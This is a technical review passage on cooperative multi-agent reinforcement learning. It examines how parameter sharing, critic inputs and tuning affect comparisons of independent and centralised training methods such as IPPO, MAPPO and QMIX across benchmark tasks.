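MAPPO and independent PPO (IPPO) often achieve similar scores, but in many of these experiments all the IPPO agents share one network, which is trained on every agent's experience. The similar scores in those experiments therefore don't show that agents can do without centralised training. Sharing a network is the strongest of several possible links between agents called "independent".

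| Link | What passes between the agents | When |
|---|---|---|
| One network for every agent | the effect of everyone's data on common parameters | every update |
| One replay buffer for every agent | observations, actions and rewards | throughout training |
| Shared reward | a number that depends on everyone's actions | every step |
| Simultaneous updates | timing | every update |
| Common random seeds | which past episodes to learn from | once, before training |
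| Common settings | the results of earlier trials by whole teams | once, before training |

### One network, everyone's data

Without parameter sharing, agent $i$ has its own parameters $\theta_i$ and changes them using a gradient $g_i$ calculated from its own data. With sharing, there is one set of parameters, and the trainer adds up the gradients:

$$\text{separate: } \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, g_i, \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j .$$

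Suppose two agents' gradients for one parameter are 0.4 and 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. With separate networks, the parameter rises by 0.04 for the first agent and 0.02 for the second. With a shared network, it rises by 0.06 for both.

A shared network also learns from more data. If ten agents play for ten million steps, each separate network gets ten million examples, while a shared one gets up to 100 million. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that their training batches grow with the number of agents for this reason. The extra examples are less informative than the same number from separate episodes, because the agents act in the same episodes and receive the same reward.

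Sharing a network helps most when success is rare. Suppose each of eight warehouse robots has a 1 per cent chance per episode of making a delivery by accident. A robot with its own network has a success of its own to learn from about once in 100 episodes, while a network shared by all eight has one about once in 13.

Parameter sharing is, in effect, a very intensive form of communication. If the agents kept separate copies of a network and averaged them after every plain gradient step, each copy would become $\theta + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j g_j$, which is the shared update with a smaller learning rate. The networked agents of Zhang and colleagues average only their critics, and only with neighbours, so they exchange less than many agents that are called independent but share parameters.

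### What the name IPPO covers

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, present IPPO as a form of independent learning. Each agent's policy and critic receive only that agent's observations. However, the agents share one set of policy parameters and one set of critic parameters, and training minimises the sum of the agents' losses. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that IPPO uses centralised training "solely through sharing network parameters". They do not count MAPPO as independent, because its critic receives the state or all agents' observations. They therefore apply the label according to the critic's inputs, even when the critic is trained on every agent's data.

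Yu and colleagues make the same distinction between IPPO and MAPPO. With both methods, agents share networks in all of the researchers' tests except one, in which a speaker has to tell a listener where to go. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) also uses one policy and one critic for all players and calls the method IPPO. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), by contrast, every agent has its own policy and critic.

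*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* lists IPPO as a method without centralised training and describes each agent as having its own networks. But its main results come from agents that share networks, and the results for separate networks are in an appendix.

Amato concludes that standard IPPO is "not technically decentralized" and that parameter sharing makes it a form of CTDE. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) goes further and calls full sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists parameter sharing as a common CTDE technique, then describes IPPO as treating other agents as part of the environment.

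Amato's classification is better for deciding what a team could do in the field, because robots with no link between them could not keep a shared network up to date. The older label still makes sense in a study that compares critics. If IPPO and MAPPO both share networks among agents, comparing them isolates the effect of the critic's input fairly well, but it does not show that agents can learn without a central trainer.

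Q-learning has the same problem. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studies what it calls "fully independent Q-learning" in teams of 2 to 288 agents that head for a single goal on a grid, but all the agents share one Q-network and one replay buffer. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a whole population also learns through one Q-network, but the paper calls this centralised learning.

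The shared buffer may affect Yamaguchi's results. It holds 100,000 transitions, so if every agent adds one per step, it covers 50,000 steps for the smallest team and about 350 for the largest. Yamaguchi finds that coordination breaks down as the grid becomes larger or more crowded, and attributes this to agents disrupting one another's learning. But adding agents also changes how much old experience the network learns from, which would not happen if each agent had its own buffer.

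### Telling the agents apart

If a shared network receives only an agent's observations, two agents with the same observations must follow the same policy. Suppose two robots meet at a junction, observe the same thing, and earn 10 if they take different corridors and 0 otherwise. If each goes left with probability $p$, they take different corridors with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. They therefore earn at most 5 on average, whereas two separate policies could earn 10 every time.

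The usual remedy is to add an agent index to the input, typically a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how this works inside the network. Before any nonlinear step, the first layer calculates

$$W o_i + w_i + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the same for every agent and $w_i$ is a set of weights that only agent $i$'s index switches on. The index therefore shifts the first layer by a fixed amount for each agent, and later layers can turn that shift into different behaviour. At the junction, it could make one robot go left and the other right.

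Terry and colleagues prove that an index is enough, in principle, for one policy to do the work of many. Once every observation carries its owner's label, no two agents ever have the same input, so a single policy can be defined by

$$\pi\big(a \mid (o,i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid o)$$

for any set of separate policies $\pi_i$. If the agents have different numbers of observations or actions, padding the shorter lists gives the network inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof of convergence to optimal policies, but the argument shows only that a suitable shared policy exists. Whether training will find it is a separate question.

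The index can also change the results a good deal. When Yamaguchi removed it, the team's success rate no longer depended on how crowded the grid was, and the errors in the value estimates varied little. Yamaguchi takes this as evidence that small differences between agents cause the instability. Since those differences came from an extra input to a shared network, the finding may not apply to agents that learn separately.

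### When sharing helps

In 2017, Gupta and colleagues were among the first to use parameter sharing for cooperative deep reinforcement learning, and it soon became routine. Fewer studies have isolated its effect. Terry and colleagues, for example, compared ways of adding an agent's index to images, but did not compare shared networks with separate ones.

Yu and colleagues compared shared and separate networks using MAPPO in ten StarCraft battles, with six runs per battle. In the easiest battles, sharing made almost no difference, with median win rates of 100 per cent for shared networks and 99.1 per cent for separate ones. When six units faced eight, the rates were 88.3 per cent with sharing and 11.4 per cent without. In MMM2, where the team has seven marines, two marauders and a medical unit, they were 90.6 and 13.0 per cent. Both versions had a centralised critic, so these gaps come from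 sharing and the larger batches it produces.

The benchmark paper provides the corresponding test for IPPO. The table gives the best average return over five runs. The figures for shared networks come from the paper's main results, and those for separate networks come from its appendix.

| Task | IPPO, separate | IPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate | MAPPO, shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCraft, two units against one | 20.15 | 20.24 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
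| StarCraft, three against five | 4.26 | 19.36 | 4.62 | 18.17 |
| StarCraft, eight against eight | 14.77 | 13.36 | 19.77 | 20.39 |
| Tiny warehouse, two robots | 8.70 | 20.22 | 17.48 | 21.16 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 5.78 | 19.78 | 13.78 | 27.00 |
| Foraging, four agents and five items | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In the three-against-five battle, the IPPO method scored about 4 or about 19, depending on whether the agents shared networks. Giving agents with separate networks a centralised critic barely changed the score. In the small warehouse, sharing added 14 points to IPPO's return, and a centralised critic without sharing added 8. In the eight-against-eight battle, however, the critic made a clear difference and sharing did not. Amato notes that IPPO can still perform well without sharing, and these results support this for some tasks but not for others.

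Parameter sharing improved the average return of the benchmark's nine algorithms in every group of tasks except the payoff-table games, although the average differences do not appear statistically significant. The gains tended to be largest where rewards were rare, as in the warehouse tasks.

In the payoff-table games, sharing a network raised returns in one case and lowered them in another. Independent Q-learners with separate networks earned 150 per episode, or 6 per round, in every run of the Climb Game. With a shared network they averaged 195, and the reported spread fits two perfect runs out of five. In the penalty game with $k=-25$, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic averaged 130 with separate networks and 50 with shared ones. Five runs are too few to explain why the effects differ.

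### When sharing harms

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which agents must act differently in the same situation. Each agent has a colour and must move to the landmark of that colour, but it cannot see its own colour. An agent with its own network only has to learn one destination, whereas a shared network that does not receive the agent's index as input has no information about which landmark that agent needs.

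They compared four arrangements, all trained with the same actor-critic algorithm. The table gives the highest total return across agents, so less negative numbers are better in the landmark tasks.

| Task | Separate networks | Shared, no index | Shared, with index | Shared within groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landmarks, 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 colours in unequal groups | −388 | −1,339 | −722 | −379 |
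| Warehouse, 8 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

The index helped in the landmark tasks but did not work as well as separate networks. In a further test with ten agents, performance with a shared, indexed network fell sharply once there were three colours. Christianos and colleagues then enlarged the network roughly in proportion to the number of colours, but the agents still did not learn the task. The researchers suspect that the agents' updates interfere with each other. If an agent that needs to go left has a gradient of 0.4 for some parameter and one that needs to go right has a gradient of −0.4, the shared update is zero and neither learns.

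The last column shows their own method, in which each group of similar agents shares one network. Before training, the agents act at random while a model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The model summarises what is distinctive about each agent in a short code, and a clustering algorithm groups agents with similar codes. This grouping would not separate agents that start out alike but need different roles later.

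The warehouse robots also had different jobs, but they learned almost nothing with separate networks. Deliveries were so rare that pooling experience mattered more than avoiding interference. In MMM2, too, sharing helped a team with three kinds of unit, even without an index. Christianos and colleagues suggest that this is because all the units need to behave similarly, for instance by attacking the same opponent. Whether sharing helps therefore depends more on how often the same input calls for different actions, and on how much each agent could learn from its own experience, than on whether the agents differ.

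Recent tests fit this pattern. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no overall benefit from enabling sharing alone. Sharing helped in a traffic task with near-identical agents but was less effective in three environments where agents have specialised roles. In *CocoRNA* (2026), a system that divides the design of an RNA molecule between agents, sharing policy parameters slightly reduced performance over six runs. The proposed explanation is that each agent had learned a policy suited to its own part of the problem.

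Sharing parameters can also conflict with an algorithm's assumptions. HAPPO updates its agents in sequence, and its guarantee depends on later agents keeping their old policies until their turn. With a shared network, the first agent's update changes every agent's policy at once. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that HAPPO became very unstable when agents shared parameters, and that some runs on MMM2 did not converge. The paper's new method also updates agents in sequence but remained stable with sharing, so careful limits on each update can reduce the problem.

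### Links that remain without a shared network

Agents with separate networks and buffers usually still receive a shared reward, from which they can sometimes infer what a distant partner has done. In the box task, the team loses 0.2 at every step and another 5 when a robot bumps into something. If a robot has only turned on the spot and the reward is −5.2, its partner must have caused the collision.

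In Yu and colleagues' football tasks, the shared reward is the sum of the players' individual rewards at each step. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, they credit each turn with the rewards from that turn and from the other players' turns that follow it. A simulator can easily combine these rewards, but a team outside a simulator would need a way to measure everyone's results and a channel to broadcast them. The agents in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* don't need this shared information because they learn from individual rewards.

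Most decentralised methods also rely on all agents running the same algorithm and updating at the same time. Amato warns that without these conditions, any convergence guarantees no longer hold, although the methods may still work. In a simulator, one program can update all the agents together, but robots in a building may start on different days, learn at different speeds or miss a week for repairs.

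Agents that learn from replay buffers may also rely on a **common random seed**, as in the neural-network version of hysteretic Q-learning that Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2017. If two agents each hold 1,000 episodes and sample separately, they pick the same episode on average once in 1,000 draws. With a common seed they pick the same episode every time, so together they learn from the same samples that a central trainer would draw from a joint buffer.

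The agents could agree on the seed before deployment, but their buffers must be the same size and stay synchronised. If one agent fails to record an episode and its numbering shifts, the two will learn from different events from then on.

**Common settings** give agents information from the results of earlier teams. For each group of tasks, the benchmark's designers trained whole teams on one task with many combinations of settings. Every agent then used the combination with the highest return, which included the learning rate. This is little information, but it can determine whether separate learners succeed. Hysteretic Q-learning, for example, finds the best joint action in the Climb Game only with a suitable ratio of learning rates. Agents that had to learn for the first time in the field would have no earlier team results to guide the choice of settings.

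## Which paradigm performs best in experiments?

No paradigm performs best across the standard tests. Changing the algorithm, the critic's input or the settings has often affected scores more than centralising training has. A centralised critic has helped most clearly when agents need information that only their partners have, and the most popular tests contain little such information.

### Battles in StarCraft

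Much of the early evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a collection of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and observes only what is within a certain distance of that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units. Researchers usually report the percentage of test battles that the team wins.

The harder battles require teamwork. Units may need to attack the same enemy until it dies, or lure enemies into a chase while staying out of reach. In a battle called Corridor, six units must block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies cannot surround them. The simulator can supply the state during training, which made SMAC a popular test for CTDE methods such as QMIX.

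In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 of these battles. It significantly outperformed QMIX in three hard ones, including Corridor, and did better than independent Q-learning. When they replaced IPPO's local critics with critics that received the full state, it performed substantially worse in a selection of hard battles. Agents shared critic networks in both versions, so this test compares critic inputs.

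Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also compared IPPO with MAPPO scores reported by another group. They adjusted IPPO's settings for individual battles and do not state how many runs they made. The table shows these scores beside later ones from Yu and colleagues, who ran each method six times. All scores are median win rates, in per cent, after at most ten million steps.

| Battle | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
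|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Six units against eight | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| Eight units against nine, mixed types | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

MAPPO's win rate in Corridor was 0 in one study and 100 per cent in the other, although both versions used centralised critics.

### What the critic receives

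Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO's performance depended heavily on how they described the battle to the critic. They compared four inputs.

- **All the agents' observations joined together.** This worked poorly, especially in large teams, because the input became very long.
- **The state that SMAC provides.** This worked better but fell short in harder battles. It omits details specific to each agent, such as which actions are available to it.
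- **The state plus the agent's own observation.** This performed well.
- **The same combination without repeated information.** This did better still in a few battles, and it is the version in the table.

Removing the repeated information could matter as much as centralising the critic. In the battle of eight mixed units against nine, MAPPO won 63.3 per cent of the time with the repeated information and 84.4 per cent without it, while IPPO won 82.8 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between runs.

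The full-state critic that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested may have done badly because it lacked the agents' local details.

With the best input, MAPPO's win rate was within four percentage points of IPPO's in 22 of the 23 battles. In the other, 27 marines against 30, MAPPO led by 24 points.

Differences between algorithms were often larger than differences between paradigms. QMIX also trains centrally, but it won only 9.4 per cent of the battles of six units against eight. Yu and colleagues found an even wider gap in football exercises, where each player's observation contains the whole state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method. It scored in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts, depending on the exercise, and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent.

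Limiting how much policies change may explain part of PPO's success. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO performed poorly without clipping in all six battles where they tried this, and lowering the learning rate did not make up the difference. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO learned worse policies when it trained on each batch of data 15 times instead of five or ten. Both groups suggest that smaller policy changes reduce non-stationarity, but neither tested this explanation directly.

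### Winning without observations

SMAC turned out to be a weak test of decentralised teamwork. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the time step and the agent's identity. An agent with such a policy cannot react to anything and can only learn what to do at each time step.

In several battles, these policies won about as often as policies with normal observations. Across MAPPO and QMIX, training this way failed to produce a good policy in only four battles. A memorised sequence of actions often works in SMAC because each battle has the same units and nearly the same starting positions every time, and chance plays a small part.

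A second test gave similar results. Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and observations and trained a model to predict QMIX's joint values from the time step alone. The model's typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15 per cent.

A better explanation for IPPO's success than memorisation is that little of the hidden information mattered. Units can see further than they can shoot, so each one observes every enemy it could attack. Memorisation does not explain IPPO's best results, because policies without observations failed in four battles, including Corridor and the other two where IPPO beat QMIX.

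Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that another needs but neither knows nor can infer from its own observations. The game in which only agent 1 sees a coin toss meets this definition, but most SMAC battles do not, because nearby units observe much the same things.

### SMACv2

SMACv2 randomises the units and starting positions in every episode. The team may start on one side of the map, facing a mirror image of its own formation, or in the centre with enemies on all sides. Unit types also differ in their sight and attack ranges. Policies without observations failed in every SMACv2 battle.

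Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO and IPPO for ten million steps, with three runs each. QMIX generally did best. It had a large lead over MAPPO in two battles and learned faster in the others, although MAPPO was still improving in several battles when training ended. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically in teams of five, ten and 20. All the methods won few battles when the enemy had extra units.

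Random starts force agents to use their observations, but they do not ensure that partners have information an agent needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge, in which six units fight five. The first unit to see an enemy can keep observing it, but each of the others can do so only with probability $p$. At the recommended setting of $p=0$, only one member of the team ever sees a given enemy. Agents also no longer receive information about which enemies they can attack.

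QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles with $p=1$, but they struggled with $p=0$ and did little better with $p=0.5$. QMIX's performance fell less than MAPPO's, perhaps because QMIX made better use of the state in training. The comparison did not include IPPO, so it does not show how much a centralised critic helps when partners hold vital information.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

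*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compared a wider range of methods in 2021. Three were independent learners, four used centralised critics and two were value factorisation methods. The 25 tasks included payoff-table games, navigation, StarCraft battles, foraging and warehouse deliveries.

Methods that learn only from fresh experience trained for 20 or 40 million steps in most tasks, and methods with replay buffers trained for a tenth as many. The researchers ran each algorithm five times on every task.

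The benchmark includes two pairs of methods that are almost identical apart from the critic. IA2C, a basic actor-critic method, has a local critic, while MAA2C's critic receives the state. IPPO and MAPPO differ in the same way. The table also compares independent Q-learning (IQL) with QMIX. The returns in the table are the best averages for agents with shared networks.

| Task | IA2C | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO | IQL | QMIX |
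|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speaker and listener | −12.6 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −18.4 | −11.6 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| StarCraft, Corridor | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Foraging, three agents and five items | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Tiny warehouse, two robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

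The benchmark paper concludes that independent learners are competitive when agents observe everything, while extensive coordination under partial observability requires joint information. The foraging and speaker–listener results fit this conclusion well, but the StarCraft results fit it less well. In MMM2, centralising the critic helped PPO but not the simpler actor-critic method, and in Corridor it halved the simpler method's return.

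The choice of algorithm could again matter more than whether the critic was centralised. In a warehouse task with two robots, switching from IA2C to IPPO added 12 points, while centralising the critic added at most one point to either method.

### How agents divide the work

Two teams can earn the same return while cooperating in different ways. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured these differences in *Coordination Matters* using STAT, a test environment where agents divide tasks scattered across a grid.

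A free agent chooses a task, travels to it and works on it until it is finished. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a time step. Finishing tasks earlier brings a higher reward, and at each step the team receives a penalty of 1 for every agent that does not complete a task. Every agent observes the full state.

Besides return, the researchers recorded four things:

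- **conflicts**, the number of tasks that more than one agent chose at the same time;
- **forced idleness**, the number of agents that lost a step because of a conflict;
- **assignment diversity**, the number of different tasks that agents were assigned at once;
- **throughput**, the number of tasks completed per step.

If three agents choose the same task, that counts as one conflict and two idle agents.

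Cardei and colleagues tested nine methods with teams of three, five and nine agents and between six and 100 tasks. They ran each method five times, for two million steps on small grids and 20 million on larger ones. DQN and FDQN used centralised control, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and MAA2C were CTDE methods, and IQL and IPPO were independent learners.

DQN needs a separate output for every joint action. Three agents with six tasks have 729 joint actions, but nine agents with 25 tasks have more than ten trillion, so DQN could run only in the three smallest settings. FDQN also controls the agents centrally but splits the joint action into parts. The remaining eight methods produced these results with nine agents and 25 tasks. The numbers of conflicts and idle agents are averages per decision point.

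| Method | Return | Conflicts | Idle agents | Tasks per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FDQN | 910 | 0.209 | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| VDN | 909 | 0.176 | 0.360 | 0.268 |
| QMIX | 900 | 0.173 | 0.365 | 0.262 |
| QTRAN | 889 | 0.185 | 0.470 | 0.265 |
| MAPPO | 908 | 0.181 | 0.241 | 0.265 |
| MAA2C | 929 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| IQL | 872 | 0.173 | 0.615 | 0.258 |
| IPPO | 908 | 0.181 | 0.241 | 0.265 |

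IQL had about as many conflicts as QMIX, but each conflict wasted the time of 3.6 agents on average, compared with 2.1 for QMIX and 1.2 for MAA2C. IQL's agents must often have crowded onto the same task. Its return was still only 6 per cent below MAA2C's.

MAA2C leads every column here, but it did not lead in every setting. With 100 tasks, QTRAN had the highest return and throughput, despite having more than five times as many conflicts as MAA2C. In the smallest setting, IPPO had the fewest conflicts. Cardei and colleagues conclude that no paradigm performs best on every measure. Methods within each paradigm also differed greatly. IPPO and IQL are both independent learners, but IQL left more than twice as many agents idle as IPPO in the nine-agent setting.

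Across all settings in the study, 121 pairs of methods had returns within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of these pairs, one method had at least twice as much forced idleness as the other. With an added penalty for losing a conflict, conflicts fell by 22 per cent for FDQN, 12 per cent for QMIX and 4 per cent for IQL. Returns, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 per cent.

Return can also be misleading when team sizes differ. Increasing the team from three agents to five raised MAPPO's throughput on 12 tasks from 0.41 to 0.56 per step, but its return fell slightly, probably because each extra agent adds to the penalty for each step. The larger team needed fewer steps (about 22 instead of 29) but more agent-steps (about 108 instead of 88).

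STAT does not measure the value of a centralised critic, because every agent already observes the state. MAPPO and IPPO have the same returns to two decimal places in seven of the nine settings. This suggests that their critics received the same information and that the two methods were effectively the same algorithm in those runs.

### Tasks that need simultaneous action

Centralised training did not solve action shadowing in the payoff-table games. The benchmark paper tested nine algorithms on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, using agents that shared networks. All nine earned essentially 10 per round when mismatched actions carried no penalty, but about 2, the payoff of the safe joint action, when the penalty was 25 or more.

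In the Climb Game, the algorithms averaged between 170 and 195 out of a possible 275. QMIX and MAPPO both averaged 175, the same as IPPO.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise found that IPPO and several value factorisation methods are prone to action shadowing in a hunting task with a penalty for failed cooperation. They suggest that StarCraft avoids the problem because agents can coordinate in stages. For example, one unit can start attacking an enemy and others can join later, whereas in the Climb Game both agents must switch actions at the same moment.

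Independent learners can sometimes succeed at tasks that require simultaneous action. In one foraging task, two agents must load every item together. IQL and IPPO collected every item in the benchmark paper, and Cardei and colleagues report returns of 0.99 and 0.91 out of 1. The payoff-table games are difficult because they heavily penalise mismatched actions.

### Tasks with hidden information

The benefit of a centralised critic is clearest in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. During training, MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards. Yu and colleagues trained for up to ten billion steps, with at least three runs per method, and took the VDN scores from an earlier study. The highest possible score is 25.

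| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | VDN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 |

VDN trains centrally but had no access to the hidden cards in the Hanabi tests. With five players, its score was closer to IPPO's than to MAPPO's, which suggests that access to the cards helped MAPPO. However, the algorithms also differ in other ways, and the Hanabi result comes from one study.

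The pattern also appears in the speaker–listener task, where only the speaker knows the destination. In the benchmark paper, centralised critics improved performance in both pairs of actor-critic methods. Yu and colleagues ran each method ten times and found that IPPO performed slightly worse than MAPPO.

Evidence from foraging is weaker. Cardei and colleagues report that, with three agents and limited vision, MAPPO achieved a return of 0.87 and IPPO 0.79. The MAPPO agents also shared the work more evenly, with a participation score of 0.85 against 0.78 for the IPPO agents, where 1 means that all agents contribute equally. With full vision, the two methods scored almost the same on both measures. In the benchmark paper's version of the task with limited vision, MAPPO scored 0.72 and IPPO 0.70, a difference too small to confirm the pattern.

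### Larger teams

Team size alone does not predict whether a centralised critic will help. In Hanabi, MAPPO's lead over IPPO grew from nothing with two players to 2.3 points with five. In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, MAPPO had a large lead only in a battle with 27 units on the team, but both methods had a median win rate of 100 per cent when 25 marines faced 25. The benchmark paper found large leads for MAPPO in battles with teams of eight and ten units, while Ellis and colleagues found the two methods almost level in SMACv2 with teams of 20.

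Results for independent Q-learning are inconsistent too. Cardei and colleagues found that its return in the foraging tests with full vision fell from 0.99 with two agents to 0.30 with three. The benchmark paper reports 0.93 for three agents with the same grid size and number of items. QMIX's scores for that task are even further apart, at 0.03 and 0.84.

Only fully centralised control has a clear problem with larger teams. In STAT, centralised DQN performed well in the smallest settings but could not run in the others.

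### Sparse rewards

In the warehouse tasks, robots receive no reward until they deliver a requested shelf. IQL, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and COMA learned almost nothing, with average returns below 1.2. The methods that did learn all used critics that estimate the value of the current situation without taking actions as input. The benchmark paper suggests that critics and value functions over joint actions need more frequent rewards.

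The successful and unsuccessful groups each include both centralised and independent methods. All the unsuccessful methods except COMA were trained for only a tenth as many steps as the successful ones, which could explain some of the failures.

Experimental results conflict on whether a centralised critic helps when rewards are sparse. Cardei and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO for 40 million steps on the benchmark paper's warehouse layouts and team sizes, and their result with four robots was the opposite of the benchmark paper's.

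| Warehouse | IPPO, benchmark paper | MAPPO, benchmark paper | IPPO, Cardei and colleagues | MAPPO, Cardei and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiny, two robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Tiny, four robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| Small, four robots | 19.8 | 27.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Cardei and colleagues used default settings, while the benchmark's researchers had tuned each algorithm on the tiny warehouse with four robots. The newer results also varied widely between runs. In the small warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, so the lack of blocking doesn't show that they coordinated well. IPPO's robots blocked each other 14 times as often and made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

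## What does a fair comparison between paradigms require?

MAPPO had a return of 49.4 in one study and 4.7 in another on the tiny warehouse task with four robots. Because one method's score can vary this much between studies, a gap between two methods is weak evidence about the effect of centralised training until researchers rule out other causes. The causes they need to rule out depend on their research question.

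### The best team and the value of information

An engineer with a good simulator may just want the best possible team. All the information is available during training, so the engineer should compare complete methods, each with the network, settings and programming tricks that suit it. Only the budget and the final test need to be the same.

Finding out what a piece of information is worth requires a different experiment. Let $J(L, I)$ be the return that learning algorithm $L$ reaches on a fixed budget when training may use information $I$. The value of some extra information $x$ to that algorithm is

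$$J(L,\ I \cup \{x\}) - J(L,\ I).$$

Both terms use the same algorithm, so everything except $x$ has to match. The answer also applies only to that algorithm. In the benchmark paper's MMM2 battle, for example, centralising the critic helped PPO but not a simpler actor-critic method.

Researchers often mistake a comparison of which algorithm performs best for a measurement of how much centralised information helps. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and the two PPO methods with searches of equal size. In the StarCraft battle of six units against eight, QMIX still won only 9.4 per cent of the time, far less than IPPO. This result helps someone choose between QMIX and IPPO, but it doesn't show that centralised information is useless, because QMIX also differs in learning values instead of policies and in reusing old experience. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks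 and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got QMIX to win 93 per cent of the time in the same battle by changing its settings, without changing the kinds of information it used.

### What else changes with the paradigm

Critic inputs often change in two ways at once between paradigms. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, the local critics take an agent's history, while the centralised critics take the true state without the history. MAPPO's critic input can also vary within one study. Yu and colleagues joined all the agents' observations together for navigation tasks, where the simulator supplies no state, but used a selection of state and local features for StarCraft. In their 2021 study, Lyu and colleagues avoided changing two things at once by giving histories to both types of critic.

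In PyMARL, the code library released with the StarCraft challenge, agents shared parameters by default, so anyone who ran its independent Q-learning unaltered was training one network on every agent's data. The benchmark's designers extended the library so that researchers could also train separate networks.

**The reward** may differ too. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and colleagues trained predators and prey on small grids, giving each independent learner its own reward and each central learner its team's total. In one setting, hunts lasted 7.6 steps longer when both sides learned centrally than when both learned independently. Giving independent learners the team's total accounted for 3.3 of those steps, so only 4.3 came from learning joint values.

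The size of a penalty can also determine whether a method seems able to coordinate. Hu and colleagues tested QMIX on a payoff table where two agents earned 12 if both chose their first action, lost 12 if only one did, and otherwise got nothing. QMIX learned the wrong joint action. When they reduced the penalty to 0.5, it learned the right one, although the best joint action had not changed.

**Network size** tends to grow with centralisation because the inputs are longer. If each observation contains 30 numbers and the first layer has 64 units, that layer has 1,920 weights in a local critic and 19,200 in a critic that takes the observations of ten agents. Published methods can differ much more. The original critic in LICA, an actor-critic method, had about 29.7 million parameters, while QMIX's mixing network had about 41,000. Size alone can affect results. When Hu and colleagues widened QMIX's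 layers from 64 units to 256, its win rate in one hard battle rose by 18 percentage points.

**Tuning effort** can change how methods rank, so each method should get the same number of trials and the same rule for picking the best settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers methods that learn from stored data, reports that tuning can change the order of published baselines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. The chosen settings can differ, since a critic with a long input may need a smaller learning rate than a local one.

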